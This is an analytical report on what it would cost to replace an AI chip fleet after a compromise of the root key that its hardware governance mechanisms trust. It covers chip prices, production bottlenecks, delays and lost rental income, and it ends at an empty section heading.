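# Cost and financing of forcibly replacing a compromised AI accelerator fleet

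## What is a compromised AI chip fleet, and why might it have to be replaced?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Examples include the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres and the tensor processing units that Google designs for its own data centres. AI developers link thousands of accelerators to train a model and then to run it for users. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for training.

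Those numbers make the chips an attractive place to enforce rules about AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, whereas an accelerator is a physical object that only a few companies can make. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. Several research groups have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to an AI chip that report or restrict how its owner uses it.

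Every such mechanism depends on a cryptographic key. A fleet is all the accelerators in service that trust the same key, whoever owns them, and it is compromised if that key fails and nobody can change it. The chips still compute as well as before, but anyone who can exploit the failure can get around the rules built into them. Restoring those rules could then mean replacing working chips in data centres.

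Nobody has yet had to replace a compromised fleet, and most of the mechanisms do not exist in a form that would hold up against a determined opponent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and places enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. However, current accelerators already use the keys to check their own software, and at least one proposal would add usage rules to chips that customers have already bought.

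### What the mechanisms would do

In location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, and a signature on the reply identifies which chip sent it. An exporter could use this to show that chips sold to one country had not been moved to another. Google already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

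Licensing goes further, since the chip stops working without permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a security module on the chip that ties its operation to a licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. The report compares this to the product licences that unlock commercial software. Petrie worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), known as offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to the regulator.

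A licence in Petrie's design is a small signed file that grants one particular chip a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. His example grants 10<sup>15</sup> of them, a little under six days at two billion ticks a second. When the chip starts up, or has used its last allowance, it looks for a fresh licence and checks four things:

- the licence names this chip and no other;
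- its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before;
- the allowance is a sensible figure;
- the signature comes from the regulator.

If all four conditions hold, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to its meter and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. A regulator can therefore stop a chip by withholding the next licence, without sending a signal.

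Other mechanisms would only report how chips were used. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, or how much computation a training run took, and an outside party could check the certificate without seeing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats such certificates as a possible basis for treaties between states that do not trust each other.

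### The root key

All of this relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked keys. The secret key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them. In the licensing scheme, the regulator keeps the secret key and the chip holds the matching public key, so the chip can check a licence but can't sign one. Custody of the secret key is therefore as much a political question as a technical one. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority, regardless of the organisation chart.

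But the public key on the chip must also be the right one, and the software doing the checking must be genuine. Secure boot is designed to ensure both. Before an accelerator runs its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware), it checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware then checks everything above it, including licences. All these checks depend on the root key. The manufacturer keeps one half of this key secret, and the chip stores what it needs to recognise a signature made with that half.

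*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) defines a hardware root of trust as an immutable base for every higher-level guarantee. If software could rewrite the root value, it could insert a false one. Designers therefore store the value in read-only memory, whose contents the factory sets permanently, or in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that can change state only once.

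The manufacturer holds the root secret in one place, perhaps well guarded, while every chip in the fleet contains the public value. Petrie is most concerned with failures that spread easily to thousands of chips, and much less with physical tampering, which takes equipment and effort for each chip. A lost root key is the clearest example of a failure that spreads, because it affects the whole fleet at once without anyone touching a chip.

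### Which failures an update can repair

Petrie briefly warns that if chip owners obtained the regulator's secret key, they could produce licences that look authentic. The manufacturer's signing key needs the same protection, because anyone who had it could make altered firmware appear legitimate. As a safeguard, he suggests having each licence signed by several regulators, or by some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds.

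He discusses the two leaks together, but recovering from them takes very different measures. In his design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key. If the regulator's secret key leaks, the regulator generates a new pair. The manufacturer puts the new public key into a new version of the firmware, signs it and sends it to owners, who install it. A counter in the chip that can only increase then blocks a return to the old version, and the chip can send the regulator a signed statement confirming the change. Getting every owner to cooperate might take months, but no hardware has to be moved.

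If the manufacturer's root key has failed, the same repair would have to arrive as a firmware update, which the chip would verify using that key. The chip could not distinguish the manufacturer's update from a forgery. The manufacturer also could not make the chip switch to a different key if the value used to check the key is stored in read-only memory, or in fuses with no room for a new value.

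A careful designer can provide spare keys and a way to retire a bad one. The Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes lists key revocation among the H100's features, along with secure boot and protection against old firmware. Whether a spare key would make replacement unnecessary depends on how many spares there are, whether the manufacturer kept their secret halves apart from the one that failed, and what the revocation covers. Outsiders cannot see these details, and Petrie remarks that public documentation of security features on AI chips is quite limited. After a compromise, an authority would therefore first need a frank answer from the manufacturer about whether the fleet has to be replaced.

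According to the same brief, a separate device authenticates the H100's firmware before the GPU is allowed to start. If the failed value is only in a companion part like that, a technician might in principle replace the part and keep the accelerator, which would cost far less than dealing with a failed root value in the accelerator's own silicon.

Some proposals would make the expensive case more likely. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which scatters thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip and stores their public keys in read-only memory. This makes the licence check much harder to remove than one in firmware, but a leaked licensing key, a nuisance under the firmware design, could become a permanent problem. The design gains security against the owner by making repair harder, and the papers that propose these mechanisms cover security at much greater length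 than repair.

A fleet can also be compromised even if no key is lost, through a mistake in the fixed circuitry or in the start-up code held in read-only memory. Baker and colleagues find that hardware flaws typically cannot be fixed after manufacture, though some firmware flaws can. They say that millions of chips with flawed security features could need replacing, and give $120 billion as an illustrative cost.

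Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, mechanisms on AI chips will probably have "irreparable design flaws". Researchers working alone on small budgets have got past the security features of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Nvidia's AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions, which several of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended. On the other hand, breaking an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s and is now rare on phones with current software. Most of this evidence concerns flaws, many of them repairable, so it is little help in estimating how often manufacturers lose root keys. Still, it suggests that an authority should not assume the root of trust will stay secure for the life of the chips.

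### What an authority could do about it

An authority facing an unrepairable compromise has three options. It can tolerate the loss, put monitoring around the chips, or replace them.

Tolerating a compromised fleet is less reckless than it sounds, because any scheme of rules built into chips would begin with a large stock of older chips outside it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses one such scheme, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), which would pair AI chips with a guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The paper predicts that older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none. A compromised fleet would join that stock, and its share of the world's computing power would shrink as newer chips came into service.

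Tolerating compromised chips is a problem because someone was relying on their controls. Both Petrie and CNAS hope that built-in controls would let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules now shut out. If such sales had gone ahead, toleration would leave those customers with powerful chips that had no working restrictions and that they would never have received otherwise. Toleration is a much easier choice when the fleet is in the data centres of a few well-known domestic companies, which a regulator can inspect and take to court.

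Outside monitoring could restore some of the lost assurance without relying on the chip. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure power use so that it could be checked against what the owner claims to be running. Versions of both could be added to existing hardware, which is their main appeal after a compromise, but neither is ready. The strongest network devices need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and the sensors probably need a separate trusted cluster to analyse their readings. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state or company determined to hide something.

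Cruder methods already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records, and Ansari reviews work in which software recognised AI training from patterns of power and network use with 95% accuracy. But that figure comes from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested the software on owners who disguise their workloads. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

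Monitoring can stand in for a mechanism that reports, but it is a poor substitute for a licence, because detecting a forbidden training run does not stop it. Baker and colleagues mention locked server enclosures that would block forbidden work from outside the chip, but these would require more new hardware. All of these devices also require access to the building, so they cannot help with chips whose location the authority does not know.

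Replacement is the only one of the three that would put enforceable rules back inside the chips, and it succeeds only if the old chips leave service. An owner who accepts new accelerators and sells the old ones adds to the world's supply of unrestricted computing power. The authority would therefore need to track the old chips until they are destroyed, and deliver new ones with a sound root key and a design that does not repeat the failure. Baker and colleagues think that replacement on this scale may be feasible over longer periods, after states have started with methods that are closer to ready. Monitoring might therefore be used while the new chips arrive, with toleration for whatever neither measure covers.

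A forced replacement is a legal or contractual order to withdraw working chips and replace them. No known law requires one for a compromised key, though the evidence is firmest for the United States. The text of the Chip Security Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) allows time to "verify or repair" a failed mechanism and does not order replacement. The Act was still under negotiation in November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). An authority that wanted to compel replacement would need to rely on a more general statute or on the terms on which the chips were sold.

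## What would the replacement hardware cost?

The only published figure for a replacement on this scale appears to be Baker and colleagues' illustrative $120 billion, based on 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

That is close to buying a whole generation of chips again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by late October 2025, excluding versions made for China. (The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and Nvidia calls this generation Hopper.) The $30,000 is a fair price for 2023, when H100s were scarce, but high for the generation as a whole. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put Hopper sales at 4 million chips and $100 billion, or $25,000 each, though both totals look rounded. At that average price, the same replacement would cost $100 billion.

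The figure leaves out the cost of swapping the chips and of the work owners would lose in the meantime. In other ways it is too high, because owners could keep much of the equipment around the chip, and few would replace an H100 with another H100 when a newer chip does the same work for less. The figure also assumes that one failure would affect all 4 million chips, but that depends on how Nvidia assigns its keys.

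### Building the estimate

A fuller estimate multiplies the size of the fleet by the net cost of dealing with each chip in it:

cost = N × (r × p + i − s)

- N is the number of chips in the fleet.
- r is the number of new chips the owner gets for each old one.
- p is the price of a new chip, including anything the owner has to buy with it.
- i is the cost per chip of removing the old hardware and installing the new.
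- s is salvage, meaning whatever the owner recovers per chip from the old hardware.

The reference fleet from here on is 500,000 B200s. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and Epoch AI prices it at $37,000. If every owner gets one new B200 for each old one (r = 1), the chips alone cost $18.5 billion.

That price is an estimate, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices. Epoch derived it mainly from analysts' figures for complete racks, minus an allowance for networking equipment, and uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000. At those prices, the reference fleet would cost between $16.5 billion and $21 billion.

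N can vary far more than the price, and the manufacturer largely controls it by deciding how many chips share a key. N also grows as long as the manufacturer keeps using the same key. If one key had covered every B200, then by Epoch's quarterly counts, a failure discovered at the end of 2024 would have affected about 200,000 chips, worth $7.4 billion. A failure discovered at the end of June 2025 would have affected 1.16 million chips, worth $43 billion, and one discovered in late October would have affected 1.6 million, worth $59 billion.

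A manufacturer could limit this by changing the key for each batch. Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200s in the first quarter of 2025, its best quarter for that chip in Epoch's table. If it had changed the key every quarter, the largest batch would have been roughly the size of the reference fleet.

Splitting the fleet into smaller batches, each with its own key, makes a leak less expensive but doesn't necessarily lower the expected cost. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that each key has a 1% chance of leaking during the chips' life. With one key for the reference fleet, there is a 1% chance of an $18.5 billion bill, for an expected cost of $185 million. With ten keys, each covering 50,000 chips, a single leak costs $1.85 billion, and the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. The expected cost is still $185 million. Splitting the fleet is probably worthwhile anyway, because the bills,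 though more frequent, would be small enough that somebody could plausibly pay them.

It is only a good trade if the keys fail separately. A thief who gets into the vault where the manufacturer keeps all ten keys can take them all. A mistake in the fixed circuitry would also be in every chip of that design, whatever its key. Only a different design protects against that, and varying the design is much more expensive than varying the key.

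### What the owner would have to buy

The cheapest case is a fault in a companion part that technicians can swap, if the B200 has such a part. If the part and labour cost $500 a chip, a figure chosen only for illustration, repairing the reference fleet would cost $250 million, a little over 1% of the full price. At $2,000 a chip, it would cost $1 billion.

If the failed value is in the accelerator's own silicon, the saving mostly disappears, because the factory joins the processor dies and their memory in one package. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes only about $900 of the around $6,400 production cost to the two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Another $2,900 goes to the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the dies and feeds them data. When a package fails its factory test, Nvidia can't recover either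 the dies or the memory, and there is little reason to think a repair shop would do better with a chip that has been running for two years. The smallest thing worth replacing is therefore the whole module: dies, memory, power circuits and the small board that carries them.

Nvidia might not sell half a million bare modules. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000, then clarified that prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. Most B200s reach customers in a GB200, which combines two B200s with one Nvidia CPU. Customers usually buy GB200s in an NVL72, a rack that holds 72 accelerators. The reference fleet would fill about 6,945 of these racks.

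The table prices the reference fleet using estimates that Epoch collected. The GB300 in the last row is the same arrangement built around the B300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory.

| What the owner buys | Price per accelerator | Reference fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Companion security part | $500 (assumed) | $0.25 billion |
| B200 alone, Huang's range | $30,000–40,000 | $15–20 billion |
| GB200 board, from the bank HSBC | $30,000–35,000 | $15–17.5 billion |
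| GB200 rack, lowest and highest estimates | $36,000–49,000 | $18–24 billion |
| GB300 rack, at the price Apple reportedly paid | $51,000–55,000 | $26–28 billion |

The estimates in the table are not fully consistent. HSBC's price for a board that includes an extra processor is lower than much of Huang's range for the accelerator alone. Analysts also disagree about the price of a GB200 rack. HSBC put it at $2.6 million, while SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put it at $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the buyer. Per accelerator, that difference is larger than the difference between HSBC's board and rack prices. Someone planning a replacement would learn more from one binding quote than from refining these estimates.

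Still, the cost depends on whether the owner can keep the servers. In a 2023 cost breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server cost about 38% more than its GPUs alone, or roughly $9,000 extra per GPU. For 500,000 H100s, that is more than $4.5 billion of equipment with nothing wrong with it. The owner could keep this equipment if ordered to replace only the modules, provided that new modules fit the old servers, but would have to scrap it or sell it second-hand if ordered to replace whole servers.

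Installation is unlikely to add much to the cost. Each $1,000 per chip adds $500 million for the reference fleet, so removal and fitting would have to cost $3,700 a chip to raise the $18.5 billion by a tenth. Swapping modules one at a time probably takes more labour than replacing whole racks, which would reduce the saving from keeping the servers.

A forced replacement differs most from an ordinary upgrade in salvage value. A company would normally sell working accelerators when it retires them, but here they are the most valuable part of the old hardware and must be shredded. If whole racks come out, the owner can recover some value from the surrounding equipment, but for the accelerators themselves s is close to zero, or slightly negative after the cost of tracking and destruction.

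### If one key covered every Blackwell

The worst case for a single generation is a failed key, or a flaw in the fixed circuitry, shared by every Blackwell chip. Epoch's table lists about 1.60 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s sold by late October 2025. Replacing them at $37,000 per B200 and $43,000 per B300 would cost $99.5 billion.

Epoch gives a 90% range for each quarter's count. The low ends add up to about 2.2 million chips and $85 billion, and the high ends to about 3.0 million and $117 billion. This combined range overstates the uncertainty unless Epoch made the same error in every quarter. But Nvidia's own count is at the top of the range. Huang said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China.

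The gap affects the cost less than it might seem, because Epoch calculated the number of chips by dividing Nvidia's reported revenue by an estimated price. If that price is too high, the count is too low, but the total stays the same. Three million chips for the same $99.5 billion would mean an average price of about $33,000. The total would change if Epoch had attributed too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which Epoch considers possible because its Hopper count is slightly above Nvidia's.

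These figures are more than a year old, and Nvidia has grown a great deal since. Epoch's later data on performance per dollar appear to show spending of $15.5 billion on GB200s and $32.0 billion on GB300s in the last quarter of 2025. At the earlier prices, that comes to about 1.16 million chips.

The chip count can be checked by converting it to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the 1.16 million chips equal about 2.94 million. Voronoi, a data graphics site, gives 2.96 million for all Nvidia's shipments that quarter. The two figures may agree only because they come from the same data, but the match does suggest that the spending figures are being read correctly. If so, replacing every Blackwell sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $136 billion.

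For 2026, Nvidia's accounts are the best guide. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July, and Epoch notes that the company had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If data-centre products made up 93% of that revenue, as they did in the following quarter, and computing rather than networking made up 82% of data-centre revenue, as in one quarter of 2025, Blackwell would have brought in about $73 billion in three months. This estimate is slightly high because it includes some software and any older chips that Nvidia sold to China.

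If sales from January to July ran between the late-2025 rate and this one, buyers had spent roughly $250 billion to $300 billion on Blackwells by the end of July 2026. That is more than twice the figure Baker and colleagues gave, even though Blackwells had been on sale for less than two years.

### Four values for the same chip

The figures so far use the price a customer pays, which is the right basis for an owner who has to buy replacements. A manufacturer replacing the chips itself would face a different cost, and an owner seeking compensation might be offered an amount different from both.

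| Measure | Per B200 | Reference fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Customer price | $37,000 | $18.5 billion |
| Production cost of the module | $6,400 | $3.2 billion |
| Production cost implied by Nvidia's margin | $9,300 | $4.7 billion |
| Book value after 18 months | $18,500–27,750 | $9.3–13.9 billion |

Epoch calculated the $6,400 by adding up component and packaging costs. It priced the memory at $14 to $17 a gigabyte, estimated what a wafer costs and how many good dies it yields, and worked out packaging costs from the revenue of TSMC, the company that makes the chips. Running the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs gave a range of $5,700 to $7,300. Much of the uncertainty comes from packages that fail their tests, which add $420 to $1,700 to the cost of each good one. The estimate excludes research, software and the server around the module.

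Nvidia's accounts suggest a higher number. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so its production costs were 25.2% of revenue. That share of $37,000 is about $9,300. The margin covers the whole company, including complete systems that probably have lower margins than the chips inside them, so $9,300 is likely too high for a bare module but may be closer to the cost of the hardware an owner would receive.

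A manufacturer could replace the reference fleet for $3 billion to $5 billion if it had spare factory capacity. If it could have sold every replacement chip to someone else, it would give up $37,000 per chip, and the cost would again be $18.5 billion. With Nvidia's revenue doubling in a year, the second case looks more realistic, and production limits would make it more so. If owners or a government bought the replacements at the normal price, Nvidia would make about $13.8 billion in gross profit on an order caused by the failure of its own key.

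Book value is what a chip is still worth in its owner's accounts after depreciation. The simplest method subtracts an equal share of the purchase price each year over the chip's accounting life. The B200s in Epoch's table are now about a year and a half old on average, and Epoch thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years. If owners use those figures in their accounts, a $37,000 chip of that age has a book value of $18,500 with a three-year life and $27,750 with a six-year life. After another year and a half, the book values are zero and $18,500, although the two chips are identical. Any scheme that paid book value would therefore pay more to owners who had depreciated their chips more slowly.

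The fourth measure is the resale price of a used chip. Epoch tracks only first sales, but the price of new chips sets a rough ceiling. New B200s cost about $14,600 per H100-equivalent. A used H100 should sell for less because it is older and uses more electricity for the same work, which means it would have lost at least two fifths of its original $25,000 price. A shortage of new chips could push the resale price above this ceiling, because some buyers would pay extra not to wait. The order itself would also disturb the market, since only buyers who expected to keep a chip out of the authorities' reach would pay full price for one about to be collected.

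### Replacing computing power instead of chips

An owner who loses 500,000 H100s needs to replace the computing capacity more than the chips themselves. Replacing them one for one would cost $12.5 billion at $25,000 each. About 198,000 B200s have the same peak 8-bit performance and would cost $7.3 billion. In the formula, r falls from 1 to 0.4, which more than offsets the higher price per chip.

The saving is larger for older fleets. Replacing 500,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper, like for like would cost $6 billion at their former price of $12,000 each. About 62,000 B200s would match them for $2.3 billion. For the 4 million H100s that Baker and colleagues had in mind, replacement by the same method would take 1.58 million B200s and cut the cost from $120 billion to $59 billion. Nvidia sold about that many B200s in the chip's first year, so the lower cost depends on a supply that might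 not exist.

No such discount is available yet for the reference fleet. Epoch rates the B300 the same as the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic, but the B300 costs $6,000 more, mostly because of its extra memory. Replacing the fleet with B300s would cost $21.5 billion.

Rubin might change that. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that its new rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped, but gave no list price, as is now usual. Epoch thinks the last flagship product to have one may have been a $199,000 server from 2020. A Rubin chip with twice the performance of a B200 saves money if it costs less than $74,000, and one with three times the performance saves money if it costs less than $111,000. Blackwell prices in 2026 are also uncertain, since the estimates above date from 2024 and 2025. However, Nvidia's gross margin rose slightly over the year to October 2026, so there is no sign of heavy discounting.

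Peak arithmetic is a crude way to decide what counts as an equal replacement, and Epoch warns that H100-equivalents are based on paper specifications. The measure can mislead about memory, for example. The 198,000 B200s would hold about 38 million gigabytes, slightly less than the 40 million in 500,000 H100s. If the old chips were H200s, though, they would have held 70 million gigabytes, and the B200s would replace little more than half of that, which an owner running large models might reasonably consider a loss.

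An owner can need fewer replacements if the new chips are especially fast at particular tasks. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power over that year. If newer chips account for much of the difference, an owner who mainly runs agents could need fewer replacements than the H100-equivalent figure implies.

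Chips from other designers cost even less, at least for the companies that design them. On Epoch's figures, an H100-equivalent costs about $5,000 in Google's seventh-generation TPU and about $6,000 in Amazon's Trainium2, against $14,600 in a B200. The two lower figures are roughly what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers. An outside customer would pay more and would also have to move its software to an unfamiliar chip. If the failed key belonged to Google, replacing a fleet of 500,000 of the same TPUs would cost it about $5.9 billion, a third of the price of the reference fleet, because Google doesn't pay a chip designer's full margin on its own hardware.

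These figures exclude buildings, cooling and power supply, which Epoch counts as substantial costs on top of the chips, because a replacement would reuse them. They would still limit how many new chips the site could run. Each H100 can draw up to 700 watts and each B200 up to 1,200, and a data centre as a whole needs roughly twice what its chips draw. A site with 500,000 H100s has 350 megawatts for its chips, but 500,000 B200s would need 600, so the owner couldn't replace every H100 with a B200 without more power.

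Matching the computing power avoids the problem, because 198,000 B200s need only about 240 megawatts. An owner might prefer to use the whole 350 megawatts, which would run about 292,000 B200s. Buying that many would cost $10.8 billion and give the site 47% more computing power than it had before the key failed. Whoever was paying would want to settle in advance whether the owner was entitled to the extra $3.5 billion of chips.

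## How long would replacement take, and what would the delay cost?

Replacement chips would have to come from production that other customers are already waiting for. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia sold about 888,000 B200s and B300s in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, replacing the reference fleet would take 56% of a quarter's output, or a little over seven weeks of production. Replacing all 2.5 million Blackwells sold by late October 2025 would take almost nine months.

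Output has roughly doubled since then. The $73 billion in Blackwell sales estimated above for the quarter to July 2026 is about 1.7 million chips, if most were B300s at $43,000. Blackwell sales were probably similar in the following quarter. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, attributes $20 billion of the company's sales to Vera Rubin, the new generation. Subtracting that leaves about $88 billion, close to the $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July (Nvidia, *Quarterly Results*, 2026).

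Prices may have risen, which would make the chip count lower. Mujtaba wrote in *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* that demand from AI firms was pushing up prices for existing GPUs. If buyers paid 20% more than $43,000, Nvidia sold about 1.4 million chips a quarter. An older forecast also suggests a lower count. According to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025), Morgan Stanley expected 70,000 to 80,000 Blackwell racks in 2026. At 72 chips a rack, that is 1.3 to 1.4 million chips a quarter, not counting Blackwells in smaller servers.

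Replacing the reference fleet would take a little under four weeks of output at 1.7 million chips a quarter. Replacing every Blackwell sold by the end of July 2026 would take 10 to 12 months, up from almost nine for those sold by late October 2025, because the stock of chips grew even faster than the factories' output. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that steady rate, all the AI chips ever sold add up to about five quarters of current production, so that is the longest replacement could take.

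No authority would get the whole output of the factories, though, and the time depends mostly on the share it does get.

| Share of Blackwell output used for replacements | Reference fleet | All Blackwells sold by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 weeks | 10–12 months |
| 50% | 8 weeks | 21–25 months |
| 25% | 15 weeks | 3.4–4.1 years |
| 10% | 38 weeks | 8.6–10.3 years |

If a quarter of the output went to replacements, replacing the whole generation would take about four years. AI chips typically last three to six years, so many owners would have retired theirs by then anyway. Nvidia could manage an order the size of the reference fleet, but probably not one for a whole generation unless governments were willing to stop most other sales.

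### What holds up production

High-bandwidth memory was the scarcest input at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 97% of the world's supply in the last quarter of that year, up from about two thirds during 2024. The memory for 500,000 B200s would cost about $1.45 billion, or 13% of that quarter's $11.2 billion market, and nearly all of that memory would have had to be diverted from other buyers.

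Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory, had been the tighter limit a year earlier. The same four companies used 99% of capacity in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added lines, and their share fell to 84% by the fourth quarter, although the type of packaging Blackwell needs remained in short supply. Analysts expected TSMC's capacity to grow by almost 50% during 2026. Extra packaging lines are little use without memory to package, and Epoch's component estimates stop at the end of 2025. But Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026, so buyers have presumably already claimed much of the new supply.

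A new order also takes time to manufacture. Epoch assumes about ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator made from it, and making the wafer takes even longer. Manufacturers then have to assemble the racks. Kao and Shih (2026), analysts at Morgan Stanley, expected Hon Hai, one of the main assemblers, to ship about 10,000 AI racks in the second quarter of 2026. The reference fleet would equal 70% of those shipments.

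Nvidia could replace the fleet faster from inventory if the chips in stock didn't contain the failed key. If Nvidia was still using that key, those chips would need replacing too. In January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost. Epoch attributes about $2.45 billion of that to unsold H200s. If 70% to 80% of the remainder was accelerators, which is Epoch's range for Nvidia's inventory as a whole, the production costs given earlier imply 480,000 to 790,000 Blackwells, about enough to replace the reference fleet.

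The H200s might be more useful. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 of them at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. If Nvidia still had them and their key was secure, they could supply 55% of the reference fleet's computing power using less electricity, though they would need different servers.

How soon the factories could make uncompromised chips depends on where the root value is stored. If Nvidia sets it in fuses, it could generate a new key and write a different value into the chips it already makes, without changing the design. Chips on the production line could be saved if their fuses were not yet set. If the value is in read-only memory, it is part of the circuit pattern, so Nvidia would have to change at least one mask, the stencil that prints the pattern on the wafer. Wafers already past that step would be scrap. A flaw in the start-up code would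 take longer still to fix, because engineers would first have to write and test a correction.

Nvidia has changed a Blackwell mask before, which Epoch says fixed a packaging problem by late 2024. Nobody outside the company seems to have estimated how long a new root value would take. If it took three months, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 15 weeks in the table would nearly double. That potential delay is a strong reason to prefer fuses or keep a tested spare design, both of which cost much less before a failure than after one.

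An owner might also take a different chip. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) forecasts strong demand for B300 racks through the first half of 2027, after which Rubin racks take over. At $710 billion a year, racks for the reference fleet would be about 3% of annual output by value, or 11 days' worth. Google's TPUs are another option. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts third-quarter 2026 shipments at roughly 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s, compared with 1.27 million for the reference fleet. But TPUs need the same kinds of memory and packaging, so switching to them would shift the shortage more than relieve it.

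### The customers who would have to wait

If replacements for the reference fleet took priority over other orders, the customers behind them would wait about four weeks longer for their chips. The world would also have 500,000 fewer working chips than it otherwise would, until factories made up the difference.

This cost is easy to count twice. If Nvidia charges the scheme the price that the next customer would have paid, the $18.5 billion already includes the value of the lost sale, and adding that customer's lost income would count the same chip again. But the price is a fair measure only if it clears the market. In a shortage, Nvidia may ration its chips instead, and some of the customers it turns away would have paid more. If they would have paid $50,000 a chip, the loss on top of the replacement bill is $13,000 a chip, or $6.5 billion for the reference fleet.

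This is also why a replacement costs society more in a boom than in a slump, when factories have spare capacity. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its next financial year, so the current market looks much more like a boom.

### Work lost while chips are off

An idle accelerator earns nothing. The rental price of $3 an hour used here is an illustration, since prices vary with contract length and market conditions. It is plausible because an owner who expected a B200 to last three years would need to earn $1.41 for every hour of those three years to recover the price of the chip alone, before paying for servers, a building or electricity.

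At $3 per chip-hour, the reference fleet earns $36 million a day. A swap that takes each chip out of service for 10 days would cost $360 million, and a 90-day gap would cost $3.2 billion. Each $1 change in the hourly price changes the loss by $12 million a day. The owner would save only about $2 million a day on electricity, assuming a price of seven cents a kilowatt-hour. The loss would be smaller if the chips were often idle.

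How long chips are out of service depends far more on whether the old ones are switched off before the new ones arrive than on how fast technicians work. Suppose the authority makes owners switch off every old chip at once, the first new ones arrive after ten weeks, and the rest follow at a steady pace. With all of Nvidia's output, the average chip would be out of service for 93 days, including the swap, at a cost of $3.4 billion. With a quarter of the output, the gap would average 134 days and cost $4.8 billion, and with a tenth, it would average 214 days and cost $7.7 billion. An authority that removed the old chips first could therefore expect a gap of about 90 days at best.

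If owners kept the old chips running until the new ones arrived, the loss would stay near $360 million regardless of the pace of production. An owner with a spare hall and enough power could reduce the loss by starting up the new racks before shutting down the old ones. The 10-day swap time is also an assumption, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that delivered chips can take additional time to come online. Even a 30-day swap, at $1.1 billion, would cost far less than any scenario in which owners shut down the old chips before the new ones arrive.

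Delivering replacements before shutting down the compromised chips weakens security, because those chips stay in use for months. But at $3 an hour, switching off one chip costs $72 a day. An authority that orders an immediate shutdown is in effect judging that a day of exposure from one compromised chip does at least that much harm. That might be right for chips held by a hostile state, but it is hard to believe for chips in the data centre of a domestic cloud company that lets inspectors in, since they could monitor the chips for most of the wait.

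### Replacing now or waiting for the next upgrade

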